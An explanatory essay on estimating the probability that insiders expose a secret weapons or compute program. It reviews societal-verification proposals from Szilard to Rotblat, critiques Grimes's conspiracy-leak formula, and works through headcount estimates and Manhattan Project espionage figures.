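# Estimating how likely a secret weapons or compute program is to be exposed by its own insiders

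## Secret programs and the people who could report them

A government that signs an arms control agreement can break it in secret. It might keep undeclared warheads, build a hidden enrichment plant (a factory that concentrates the kind of uranium that bombs need), or, under an agreement on artificial intelligence, run more computing power than it admits to. Other governments look for cheating with satellites, sensors and inspectors, but sometimes they learn of it from a person who works on the program. Analysts who study exposure by insiders try to estimate how likely it is, given the number of people in a program and the years they work on it, that at least one of them tells an outsider and the outsider then confirms the story.

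A state deciding whether to trust an agreement needs to estimate how likely insiders are to expose a secret program, because it wants to know how long a rival could hide a violation and whether exposure would come before the hidden weapons changed the balance of power. A state deciding whether to cheat needs the same estimate, but it has better information. It knows how many people it will employ, and it can hire fewer of them, choose them for loyalty and threaten their families, while the outside state has to guess at all this. The estimate also matters to governments that comply. In *On Disarmament* (1961), a paper for the Pugwash meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, the physicist Leo Szilard observed that any great power could walk out of a disarmament treaty if the others failed to convince it that they were complying. A government that keeps its word therefore still has to persuade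 the others, and its engineers' silence is persuasive only if engineers in a cheating state would have talked.

### Insiders, reports and detection

A covert program is a weapons or compute project that a government or firm hides from those entitled to know about it. Suppose a country signs a treaty against new enrichment plants, then builds one underneath a fertilizer factory, with 500 people working on the site. All 500 are insiders, because their work gives them some access to the program. Most of them, including the welders, cooks and lorry drivers, think they work for a fertilizer company, and the managers keep them believing it. Dividing work so that each person learns only what their task requires is called compartmentalization. Perhaps 120 engineers and managers are witting insiders, meaning they know that the plant is secret and that the treaty forbids it. For most purposes, these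 are the insiders to count, because people can't report a violation they don't recognise.

A report is a deliberate disclosure by an insider to an outsider who could act on it, whether an inspectorate, a foreign government or the press. Detection occurs when an outside party has credible evidence that the program exists. A report does not always lead to detection. If an engineer in the program writes to the inspectorate that polices the treaty, the inspectorate may take her for a crank and file the letter. If inspectors instead visit the factory and find particles of enriched uranium, the program has been detected. A villager who writes to the inspectorate about guarded lorries at night may also bring about detection, but his letter is not a report because he is not an insider. A welder's careless remark in a bar is not a report either, because he did not mean to disclose anything.

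The reporting rate, *p*, is the chance that one witting insider makes a report in one year. A person-year is one insider working for one year, so if the plant runs for five years, its 120 witting insiders add up to 600 person-years.

### Four ways for a secret to get out

Insiders can disclose a secret program in four quite different ways, which writers on the subject tend to conflate. An insider can leak to the public, directly or through a journalist, without needing an inspectorate, but the government learns of the leak when everyone else does and starts looking for the culprit. A report to an inspectorate can stay confidential, provided that a treaty has set up the office and the insider can reach it safely. A defector leaves the country and tells a foreign government what he knows, which may happen years after he stopped working on the program. A foreign intelligence service can also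 recruit an insider, persuading or paying him to supply secrets, often while he stays in his post.

Unlike other kinds of exposure, recruitment depends on how hard a foreign service tries as well as on the insider's conscience. Historians are also most likely to miss this kind, because a service with a source inside a program has strong reason to keep him secret.

The best-known work on the subject, Joseph Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993), mixes these cases. It lists Andrei Sakharov, Mordechai Vanunu and the Rosenbergs together as people whom states had punished for putting conscience above national law. The Soviet authorities exiled Sakharov, a designer of their hydrogen bomb, for public dissent, but he had not exposed a secret program. Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, described the program there to a British newspaper. Julius Rosenberg passed American military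 secrets to Soviet intelligence. Vanunu's case is the closest to that of the engineer with her letter, but no treaty barred Israel from the program he described.

From here on, all four kinds count as reports if the disclosure would reveal the program to somebody able to act on it. The channel matters little for exposure. A complaint to one's own superior does not count, and neither does selling a foreign service an unrelated secret. A rate derived from convicted spies mostly reflects how often spies are recruited, so it may be a poor guide to how many engineers would write to an inspectorate that had asked them to.

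### "Inspection by the people"

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University, dates the idea to an essay Szilard published in 1946. The idea became a detailed proposal in the late 1950s, when the United Nations was debating general disarmament and planners were worried about how much inspectors could find.

Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, led a study of that problem. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) argued that physical inspection cannot cover all the technical routes a determined government could take to the same weapon, but that every large evasion takes a lot of people. By his figures, an intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to produce and an hour of labor about $5 with overheads, so each missile took 400,000 hours, or 200 person-years. He reckoned that a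 country would need 200 to 400 missiles to devastate a large rival, and therefore 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work. He concluded that "defection by even one man" would reveal such an effort.

Melman therefore wanted disarmament treaties to require citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would protect them and help them move abroad if necessary. Citizens could send their reports by ordinary post. To check that the government was not intercepting them, the inspectorate would keep mailing itself letters from all over the country and see whether they arrived.

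The calculation gives the number of people involved but not how often they report the program. If every one of those person-years belonged to a witting insider and carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report, the smaller missile program would produce about four reports. At one in a million, it would have roughly a 4 percent chance of producing any. Melman gave no rate that would help a reader choose between the two. He commissioned opinion polls on whether people would report, but conceded that the answers could not predict what they would do. He also acknowledged that clandestine arms production had succeeded before with many participants, for example in Weimar Germany, which suggests that numbers alone will not necessarily expose a program. He argued that those societies had lacked the public support for reporting that a popular treaty could create.

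Lewis Bohn independently reached a similar idea, which he called non-physical inspection. Rotblat cites a memorandum Bohn wrote in 1956 at the RAND Corporation, the American defense research institute. Inspectors would look for knowledge of a violation in people's minds, rather than for a facility or a tremor in the ground (Bansak 2012). RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes the same approach, a search for violations "in people, not in places" that would supplement physical inspection. Bohn's *Whose Nuclear Test* (1963) later applied it to a ban on nuclear tests.

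Bohn insisted on law more than Melman did. In the passage Rotblat quotes, he asked that each government make it a domestic crime to violate the agreement or to withhold information about a violation from the control agency. A government that failed to publicise these laws would itself commit a major violation. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included a duty to report in the revised United Nations Charter they drafted in *World Peace Through World Law*. Anyone with information about a violation would have to report it at once to a UN Inspection Service. The General Assembly would regulate rewards and asylum for those who did, and no nation could penalize them.

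Szilard came closest to asking how often citizen reporting would work. He doubted that any number of foreign inspectors could find bombs that the Soviet government wanted to hide, so he relied on citizens, and suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars for an American who disclosed a major violation. But he realized that if nobody was cheating, people would search, find nothing and lose interest, so he proposed a game. The government would appoint committees of three to seven people, give each committee one bomb or rocket to hide, and double the members' salaries for as long as it stayed hidden. It would describe each hiding place in a sealed envelope and deposit these envelopes, mixed with blank ones, with an international commission. Citizens would hunt for the bombs, and foreign governments would occasionally open a random sample of envelopes to estimate how long a bomb could stay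 hidden. Szilard thought that if bombs rarely stayed hidden for more than a year or two, nobody would risk hiding one for real.

The game is a clever design for measuring exposure, and it shows that at least one of the early authors had thought of the missing number. Szilard did not estimate that number, though, and the game would not quite have measured it. He claimed that illegal bombs would be as likely to be discovered as bombs in the game. But a citizen who turns in a game bomb is helping his government and risks very little, while an insider who exposes a real one may go to prison. The game also tests how well the public searches more than whether the people who hid the bombs would talk.

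The idea faded in the 1960s. Bansak attributes this to the worsening Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which gave verification a new focus. In *Arms Control Procedure* (1971), a law journal article, Barry Portnoy tried to revive the idea for the American and Soviet talks on strategic weapons. For reporting to work, he wrote, enough people must be willing to report, have a safe way to communicate, know of the violation and recognise it as one. The authority that receives the reports must also be able to tell true ones from false ones.

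Portnoy thought willingness would be the hardest of these to secure. He expected that people would probably do nothing if a treaty required them to report but their government plainly wanted silence. His doubts about knowledge were more damaging to Melman's argument. Earlier writers had pointed to the 80,000 parts of the V-2, the German rocket of the Second World War, as proof that a government could not keep every potential reporter out of the factory. Portnoy asked how many of the workers would realise what they were contributing to, and guessed that in a society like the Soviet Union the number might be very small. He also noted that the number of people needed for a violation depends on what the treaty bans. Adding enough missiles to upset a balance of more than a thousand on each side would take many thousands of people, but under a ban on all nuclear weapons, a handful of scientists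 and politicians might assemble three or four warheads small enough to fit in suitcases.

### Rotblat's proposal and the objections to it

Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found the Pugwash movement, took up the idea again after the Cold War and named it "societal verification." His argument assumed a world in which nuclear weapons are banned. He wrote that a verification system that is 90 to 95 percent effective is generally good enough for ordinary arms. In a disarmed world, however, even a few hidden bombs would let their owner blackmail others, so verification has to be nearly perfect, and he did not believe that technology alone could achieve that.

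He proposed two ways to fill the gap. The first was citizen's reporting, under a treaty clause that would require every party to make it a right and a civic duty in national law to tell an international authority about violations, so that doing so would no longer be treason. The second was whistle-blowing by scientists and engineers, whose organizations would act as watchdogs. They would keep a register of specialists and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing, or when a laboratory hired more young physicists than its stated purpose would require.

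Rotblat answered the obvious objections himself, with mixed success. Some would call reporting a form of betrayal. He replied that people already have several loyalties, to family, profession and nation, and that nuclear weapons call for a further loyalty to mankind, though he admitted that this would take a good deal of education. The objection about dictatorships was harder to answer. He argued that a state like Saddam Hussein's Iraq would either refuse the treaty, and so reveal its intentions, or join and have to accept monitoring offices on its soil, which would make reporting easier. An office in Baghdad would give an Iraqi engineer somewhere to report, but it would do much less about the police who might be watching it. Rotblat accepted that inspectors would need to be more vigilant in such countries.

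A government that meant to cheat could bury the system in hoaxes, so Portnoy suggested ignoring anonymous reports, investigating the reporter's good faith before acting, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. These measures would protect the inspectorate but put frightened insiders at greater risk, because they would have to sign their names, a drawback he does not discuss. Bohn had wanted telephone offices that would take anonymous calls. As a model for sorting complaints from individuals, Portnoy looked to the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953, rejected about 95 percent of them without involving the government concerned, and sent on only about 18 cases. So a small office can cope with many weak claims, at least where the claimants do not risk a charge of treason.

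Rotblat never gave a reporting rate. He wrote that "only a few reports" would be enough to start an investigation and that enough people would come forward. He relied on the 1958 polls, which Melman had commissioned but distrusted, for the second claim.

Governments have not taken up his clause. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* reports that such a clause was proposed during the negotiation of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 2017 ban that the nuclear powers have stayed out of, but the negotiators did not agree on it. Bryan Lee, a nonproliferation specialist, wrote in WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* that most states have failed to pass or enforce even basic laws to protect corporate whistleblowers, and that messages on social networks are not anonymous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's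 *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) dropped insiders from the concept. The working group that wrote it, which included American officials, used the term to mean the use of satellite images, social media and outside experts, and explicitly did not want to rely on turning citizens into whistleblowers or amateur spies.

Several proposals for verifying international agreements on AI development list whistleblowers among their methods, along with satellite imagery and data center inspections.

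## The basic formula: headcount, time and the chance of one report

Melman worked out how many person-years a hidden missile program would need, but he had no way to estimate how many reports those person-years would produce. That estimate requires a reporting rate and some elementary probability.

Suppose a witting insider has a reporting rate of *p*. The chance that she stays silent for a year is 1 − *p*. For *N* insiders to stay silent for *t* years, the same thing has to happen in every one of *Nt* person-years. If they all decide separately, the chance of that is 1 − *p* raised to the power *Nt*, and the chance of at least one report is the remainder:

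1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost exactly e^(−*p*), where e is about 2.718, so the formula simplifies to:

1 − exp(−*pNt*)

Here exp(−*pNt*) means e raised to the power −*pNt*. The two forms barely differ. For 500 person-years at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact formula gives 39.4 percent and the simpler one gives 39.3 percent.

The expected number of reports is *pNt*. In this formula the risk depends only on that product, so for a given *p*, 100 insiders over 50 years carry the same risk as 5,000 over one year. The hazard, or the rate at which a first report arrives for the whole program, is *pN* a year, and the average wait for a first report is 1/(*pN*) years.

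The enrichment plant under the fertilizer factory has 120 witting insiders and involves five years of work. If each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it per year, the average wait for a report is a little over eight years, and the chance of one within five years is 45 percent. At 4 in a million, the average wait is about 2,000 years and the five-year chance is a quarter of one percent. Counting all 500 people on the site at the higher rate would give 92 percent, a large overestimate because the cooks and welders know nothing about the program.

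The table gives the chance of at least one report within five years. Its last row gives the number of witting insiders at which that chance reaches 50%.

| Witting insiders | *p* = 4 in a million | *p* = 1 in 100,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
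| Insiders for a 50% chance | 35,000 | 14,000 | 1,400 | 140 |

An even chance of exposure takes about 0.69/*p* person-years, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A 95 percent chance takes about 3/*p*, and a 5 percent chance about 0.05/*p*, so a program's person-years have to grow nearly sixtyfold to take it from very probably safe to very probably exposed. The rates in the table differ by a factor of 250, so for many programs the choice of *p* determines whether exposure looks likely, whatever the exact headcount.

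The insiders don't have to be equally willing to talk. Small chances can be added together, so *p* can be their average. One person with a 10 percent chance of reporting and 999 who would never report give the same hazard as 1,000 people with a 1 in 10,000 chance each. The assumption that insiders decide independently is more likely to fail, since a threat or a colleague's example can sway many of them at once.

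### Where 4 in a million comes from

The lowest rate in the table comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), in which the physicist David Robert Grimes examined whether scientific conspiracies could stay secret. He assumed that one leak from any conspirator, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the whole scheme. He wrote the chance of exposure by time *t* as 1 − exp(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* is the hazard. This is close but not identical to the simple formula above.

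To find *p*, he took three secrets that had come out. PRISM was an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment from them, until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst made public in 1998. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for *p*:

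*p* > 1 − (1 − ln 2/*t*)^(1/*N*)

| Case | People counted | Years | Person-years | Resulting *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 245 in a million |

Grimes knew his headcounts were crude and deliberately chose high ones, because a larger *N* gives a smaller *p*, which makes a secret look easier to keep. The 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. The 6,700 for Tuskegee is a modern count of officers in the whole Public Health Service, though its much smaller venereal disease division ran the study. For the FBI he used 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents had done the hair analysis at the center of the scandal. He counted time from 1947 for Tuskegee, when penicillin could have cured the men, and from 1992 for the FBI, when Whitehurst began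 writing to his superiors.

PRISM and Tuskegee give almost the same rate because the formula depends almost entirely on person-years, and 30,000 people times 6 years happens to be close to 6,700 people times 25 years. Both headcounts are guesses at an upper limit, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the rate. The FBI case gives a rate 60 times higher. When Grimes instead counted from 1932, the year the FBI founded its laboratory, the rate was still five times the other two.

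He then applied the lowest rate, 4.09 in a million, to four popular conspiracy theories and calculated how long each would take to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. The last column of the next table gives the time calculated from the simple formula, 1 − exp(−*pNt*), at the same rate.

| Alleged conspiracy | People counted | Years to 95%, Grimes | Years to 95%, plain form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked moon landings | 411,000 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
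| Climate fraud, with scientific bodies | 405,000 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Climate fraud, climate scientists only | 29,000 | 26.8 | 25.2 |
| Vaccine cover-up, with drug companies | 736,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Vaccine cover-up, two health agencies only | 22,000 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| Suppressed cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

### A hazard that cannot pass 1

The two columns agree for small groups but differ for large ones because Grimes uses *φ*, the probability of at least one leak in a year, as if it were a rate. Unlike a rate, a probability cannot exceed 1. If 411,000 people each have a 4.09 in a million chance of leaking in a year, the expected rate is about 1.7 leaks a year, while the probability of at least one leak in a year is 0.81. Because his formula caps the rate at 1 a year, it takes at least about three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, however many people know the secret. Even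 if everyone on Earth knew it, the formula would give the secret a 37 percent chance of surviving the first year.

Grimes was trying to show that huge conspiracies fail, so an error that makes exposure look less likely does not weaken his argument. It could mislead anyone who borrows the formula for arms control, even for smaller programs, because the size of the error depends on *pN*, not headcount alone. With 10,000 witting insiders, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting per year, his formula takes three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. If the insiders decide separately, it takes less than four months.

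The ceiling also makes the result depend on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the model with a weekly rate of 7.69 in 100 million, which is 4 in a million divided by 52. This raised the ceiling on the hazard from 1 per year to 1 per week, which hardly constrains the result. For a plot by 14 drug companies with 886,640 staff, Grimes found a 95 percent chance of exposure after 45 weeks. His yearly version of the formula would have given about 160 weeks for the same people. The plain form gives 44 weeks whether time is counted in weeks or years, so there is little reason to use the version with a ceiling.

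### What the limit of 1,000 people means

The best-known result from 2016 is that a conspiracy of 1,000 people or more quickly fails. Oxford University's public summary, *Too many minions spoil the plot*, gave limits on size: at most 2,521 people for a plot to last five years, fewer than 1,000 for more than a decade, and fewer than 125 for a century.

Grimes's limits are the largest numbers of people who could take part while keeping the chance of exposure at or below 5 percent, a threshold that the summary left out. With 2,521 people, the secret has a 95 percent chance of lasting five years. At his rate, the chance of exposure in five years reaches 50 percent with about 34,000 people, more than 13 times as many.

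At his rate of 4 in a million per person per year, a program of 1,000 people has a 4 percent chance of exposure after ten years, 5 percent after about twelve and a half, and 50 percent only after about 170. A 5 percent threshold might suit a plotter who can't bear much risk, but a treaty partner wants to know when exposure becomes likely. A partner who accepted this rate would conclude that a program of 1,000 is almost certain to stay hidden for as long as it matters. Whether anyone should accept the rate depends on the cases used to estimate it.

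### Three secrets that came out

PRISM, Tuskegee and the FBI scandal, the three cases Grimes used, all became public. Leaving out secrets that held pushes the estimated leak rate up, because they would add person-years without adding leaks. Three exposures over the 350,500 person-years in his table give a pooled rate of about 9 in a million per person-year. If ten more programs of Tuskegee's size and length had never come out, the same three exposures would be spread over about two million person-years, and the rate would fall to about 1.5 in a million. Nobody knows how many such programs there were.

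Economists face the same difficulty with price-fixing cartels, since they can mostly study only those that the authorities caught. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, modelled cartels that can either collapse on their own or be discovered. If all cartels face the same risks, the discovered ones last as long on average as the rest, so they are a fair sample of duration. But duration depends on the rates of both collapse and discovery, and the data cannot separate the two. Harrington and Wei pointed out that the yearly rate of about 15 percent found in earlier studies is the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, not the chance that the authorities catch it, as many writers had assumed.

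Their argument also applies to covert programs, which governments sometimes abandon for reasons unrelated to exposure. If 15 percent of such programs ended quietly each year and insiders exposed 1 percent, the exposed ones would have run for a little over six years on average, because few programs would last much longer. An analyst who saw only the exposed programs and followed Grimes's method would put the annual chance of exposure at about 11 percent, eleven times the true figure.

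Harrington and Wei found that if programs differ in how likely they are to leak, the discovered ones are not a representative sample, even of how long programs last. The bias they estimated for cartels was modest. That is somewhat reassuring, but Grimes had only three secrets to work from, whereas competition authorities have convicted hundreds of cartels.

Grimes conceded that using exposed conspiracies might make *p* too high. He thought his inflated headcounts more than made up for this, and added that even small conspiracies such as Watergate have come out quickly, but Watergate is also a secret that was exposed. His argument about headcounts is better, because the error there could be very large. The science writer Martin Robbins, in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017), called the data "basically nonsense" and objected that the number of people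 who knew about PRISM might have been hundreds or even tens. With 300 people instead of 30,000, the PRISM estimate of *p* rises a hundredfold, to about 4 in 10,000. Selecting exposed secrets makes *p* too high and the inflated headcounts make it too low, and three cases can't show which error is larger.

Grimes divided by the entire staff of each institution, so 4 in a million is a rate per employee, and most of those employees knew nothing. It is not a reporting rate for people who know the secret, so it doesn't apply to the 120 engineers and managers at the enrichment plant. It applies only to a count of all employees, and only if the share of them who know the secret is similar to the share in the institutions Grimes studied.

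The philosopher Kurtis Hagen has examined the three cases most closely. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), he noted that the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals throughout, so the study was never secret in the way a hidden weapons plant is. He also objected to counting from 1947. The doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932, so the deception lasted 40 years rather than 25. Counting from 1932 would lower the Tuskegee rate to about 2.6 in a million.

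The Tuskegee case is compatible with the formula, although Hagen argued that it refutes the model because, by Grimes's own count, 6,700 people kept quiet for four decades. At a leak probability of 4.09 in a million per person per year, a group of that size has about a one in three chance of keeping its secret for 40 years. The case is still evidence against the claim that large conspiracies quickly fail.

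His objection to the assumption that one leak is enough seems stronger. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed information about the agency's surveillance. None of them made the surveillance an acknowledged fact, as Snowden later did, and Hagen attributes the difference to Snowden's proof. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and a separate group sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* without result. Measuring how long a secret lasted before it was exposed therefore leaves out the failed reports. Insiders may report more often than Grimes's figure implies, and each report may be less likely to expose the secret than he assumes.

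### When the headcount changes

The formula still works when a program's headcount changes over time, because *Nt* is a count of person-years, which can be added up year by year. If a program employs 200, 600, 1,000, 1,000 and 400 witting insiders in successive years, the total is 3,200 person-years. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per person-year, the chance of a report is 27 percent. If headcount changes continuously, *Nt* becomes the area under the curve of headcount against time.

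Grimes got this wrong in 2016. For secrets that need no upkeep, he let the number of conspirators fall as they died or were removed, but he multiplied the hazard at the end of the period by the whole elapsed time. In the five-year example, that is the same as assuming the program employed only 400 people throughout. His curves rose, peaked and then fell, even though the chance that a secret has already been exposed cannot fall over time. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes accepted the point the same day.

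Grimes's *Correction* (2016) appeared on 1 March and replaced the faulty product with an integral over time. One of his examples has 5,000 conspirators, each with a 5 in a million chance per year of exposing the secret, and their number halves every ten years. Under the original formula, the probability of exposure peaked at 12 percent after 14 years and then declined. Under the corrected one, it reaches 20 percent after 14 years and keeps rising towards 30. His estimates for the moon landings and the other theories did not change, because they assumed a constant headcount.

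The correction also replaced one of his limits. Originally he wrote that a single event stays below a 5 percent chance of exposure only if no more than about 650 people took part. The new limit is 1,328, but it covers only the first ten years, while he meant the original limit to hold for all time. Summing the corrected hazard over the participants' remaining lives, with his mortality curve and starting age of 40, lowers the lifetime limit to about 380.

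Some readers' complaints still stood after the correction. The economist Richard Tol noted in the same discussion that statisticians had published models with changing hazards decades earlier. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that applying them to conspiracies was new, and that having three estimates of *p* was better than having none. Both seem right, since the mathematics is standard and the remaining question is empirical.

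In 2021, Grimes applied the corrected formula to a group that grows. If only the roughly 53,000 staff of public health bodies had to keep a COVID-19 secret, the chance of exposure would reach 95 percent after 740 weeks. When he added researchers, that time fell to 97 weeks. He estimated their number from the rising count of published papers, assuming three new authors per paper.

Getting rid of people who know may not reduce a government's risk of exposure. Grimes considered a conspiracy that loses members at a steady rate, and suggested that the survivors would panic, making each one's chance of leaking rise in inverse proportion to their number. Under the corrected formula, the two effects cancel almost exactly while the chances remain small, so the hazard stays close to its starting level. The proportional rise is only his assumption, but it is a useful benchmark.

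People who leave in the ordinary way are a bigger omission. The Correspondent, a news site, explained the constant headcount by saying that when staff leave an agency, others have to learn the secret in their place, so the group does not shrink. But the group grows, because those who left still know. In a program with 1,000 posts that replaces a tenth of its staff each year, employees will have served 10,000 person-years after ten years. Another 1,000 people will have left, and they will have known the secret for a total of about 5,000 person-years since leaving. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per person-year, counting them raises the ten-year chance of a report from 63 to 78 percent. After 20 years, former staff will have accumulated as many person-years as the people in post. If the program closes after ten years, 2,000 people will still know about it, and the yearly chance of a report will fall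 only as they die.

Former insiders may not report at the same rate as current staff. A retired engineer may have less to lose and may be able to travel, but he no longer has access to documents, and his knowledge becomes more outdated every year. The formula can account for this by multiplying the person-years of former staff by their own rate and adding the result to the same product for current staff. A disclosure from someone who left eight years ago may show that a program existed without showing where it is now.

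## How many people a secret program needs

The formula needs a count of witting person-years, and a government that hides a program won't supply one, so an outside analyst has to build the count from the work itself. The method is to list the jobs that the program can't do without, estimate how many people each job takes and for how long, allow for turnover, and then judge what share of the people in each job would know that the program is secret and forbidden. Most programs need people to build the site, supply it, operate it, do the science, guard it and oversee the whole effort from a ministry or head office. Adding up over these jobs gives:

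witting person-years = sum of (posts × years × witting share)

The table applies this to the enrichment plant under the fertilizer factory. The numbers are only illustrative, but they match the earlier example's 500 people and 120 witting insiders.

| Job | Posts | Yearly turnover | People employed over five years | Witting share | Witting insiders in post | Witting people over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
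| Construction and maintenance | 200 | 30% | 500 | 4% | 8 | 20 |
| Supply and transport | 90 | 20% | 180 | 10% | 9 | 18 |
| Operation | 100 | 10% | 150 | 50% | 50 | 75 |
| Science and engineering | 40 | 5% | 50 | 100% | 40 | 50 |
| Security and catering | 60 | 20% | 120 | 5% | 3 | 6 |
| Oversight | 10 | 10% | 15 | 100% | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 500 | | 1,015 | | 120 | 184 |

Builders and maintenance crews hold 40 percent of the posts but make up 7 percent of the witting insiders, while scientists and engineers hold 8 percent of the posts and make up a third of the insiders. Over five years, 64 people leave the site knowing what it is. They spend an average of two and a half years outside during that period, which adds 160 person-years to the 600 from current staff. If former staff report at the same rate as current staff, 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one report over the five years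 rises from 45 to 53 percent.

### The witting share

The formula multiplies headcount by the witting share, so the same percentage error in either one has the same effect on the estimated number of witting insiders. If all 100 operators knew the secret instead of half, the plant would have 50 more witting insiders, the same increase as from hiring about 200 more people in the existing mix of jobs.

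The witting share is probably a larger source of error than the headcount. An analyst who knows the size of a building and the technology inside it can make a reasonable guess at the headcount from similar plants elsewhere, but has no comparable evidence of what the managers have told the crew. The estimate of the headcount might be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the estimate of the witting share by a factor of ten.

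A government can also change the share of workers who know the program's purpose more easily than it can change the number of workers it needs. Compartmentalization makes the work somewhat less efficient, because people who don't know what they are making are worse at spotting mistakes, but they can still do jobs such as welding.

The share also depends on what an insider has to know. Brumfiel (2013) reported for NPR that Olli Heinonen, who once led inspections for the International Atomic Energy Agency, doubted that "the guy on the facility floor" of Iran's enrichment plants knew the program's true intention. Heinonen thought that perhaps very few people in the country did. If a treaty bans building a bomb, the witting share in such a plant is tiny. If it bans undeclared enrichment, a floor worker only needs to know that he is enriching uranium and that his government hasn't told the inspectors.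 A treaty that bans something visible to ordinary staff therefore creates more potential reporters than one that bans a purpose.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the best-known large secret program, and its personnel records survive. It broke no treaty, so for this program "witting" means knowing that the aim was an atomic bomb.

The Manhattan Project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, 22 months after work began in earnest. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) takes its numbers from a once-secret postwar report on personnel. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* gives a peak of nearly 129,000, which includes military personnel.

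The peak leaves out everyone who had already left. By the end of 1946, the contractors had made about 610,000 hires, and more than 560,000 people had left. Wellerstein assumed that the project replaced about 17 percent of its workers every month, the rate that best reproduced the total, and estimated that it had made about 485,000 hires by the time the bombs fell on Japan. Some people may have joined twice, so there could be fewer individuals. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a similar figure, more than 500,000 over five years.

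Monthly turnover averaged 20 percent among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and 17 percent among those at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. Among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants, it was 6.6 percent. Many left unhappily. At Hanford, 13 percent of the builders who resigned blamed poor working conditions, and managers had fired a little over 40 percent of those who left the Oak Ridge operating staff. On Wellerstein's figures, at least 350,000 people had come and gone by August 1945. They would have been a serious security problem if they had known the secret, but almost none of them knew what the project was for.

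According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* on why people joined the Manhattan Project, only officials and top scientists understood the project's aim. When Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be working on, the interviewer told him only that it was secret. The project also kept Oak Ridge and Hanford off maps, although they grew to 75,000 and 50,000 inhabitants, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*

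None of these accounts estimates how many people knew the project's aim. Wellerstein reads the employment graph as showing a couple of thousand staff at most at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, and its related sites. Some of them knew little, while senior people at other sites knew a great deal. If 5,000 people, about 4 percent of the peak workforce, knew the aim for an average of two years each, they account for 10,000 person-years. The whole workforce put in roughly 260,000 person-years if employment rose in a straight line to the peak and stayed there until August 1945.

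The number of known spies can be compared with both totals. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of how Soviet intelligence penetrated the project, covers seven by name. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall each passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass handed over part of its triggering mechanism, and Russell McNutt supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge. George Koval, Oscar Seborer and Alan Nunn May also spied for the Soviet Union. Nunn May had access to the Canadian side of the work. An eighth source, never identified, sent data on plutonium.

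Leaving out Nunn May, there were seven spies over 260,000 person-years, or about 27 per million person-years. An analyst using Grimes's rate of 4 in a million, which is also per employee, would have expected one disclosure. Over the 10,000 witting person-years, the rate is 7 in 10,000, about 26 times the rate of 27 in a million. An analyst who applied the higher rate to everyone on the payroll would expect about 180 spies.

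These are minimum rates because they include only known spies. They also come from an unusual situation, in which the Soviet Union was then an American ally and had an intelligence service eager for whatever it could get. Most of the spies acted from ideology, and Hall, who was 19, approached the Soviets himself.

Fuchs's case shows how the need for talent works against security. He had been a Communist Party activist in Germany before he fled the Nazis. During the war, the project's security officers could not be choosy about people with rare skills, who were also the people who had to know the secret. A program can select its cooks for loyalty because they are easy to replace, but it has less freedom to reject the experts it would most like to screen.

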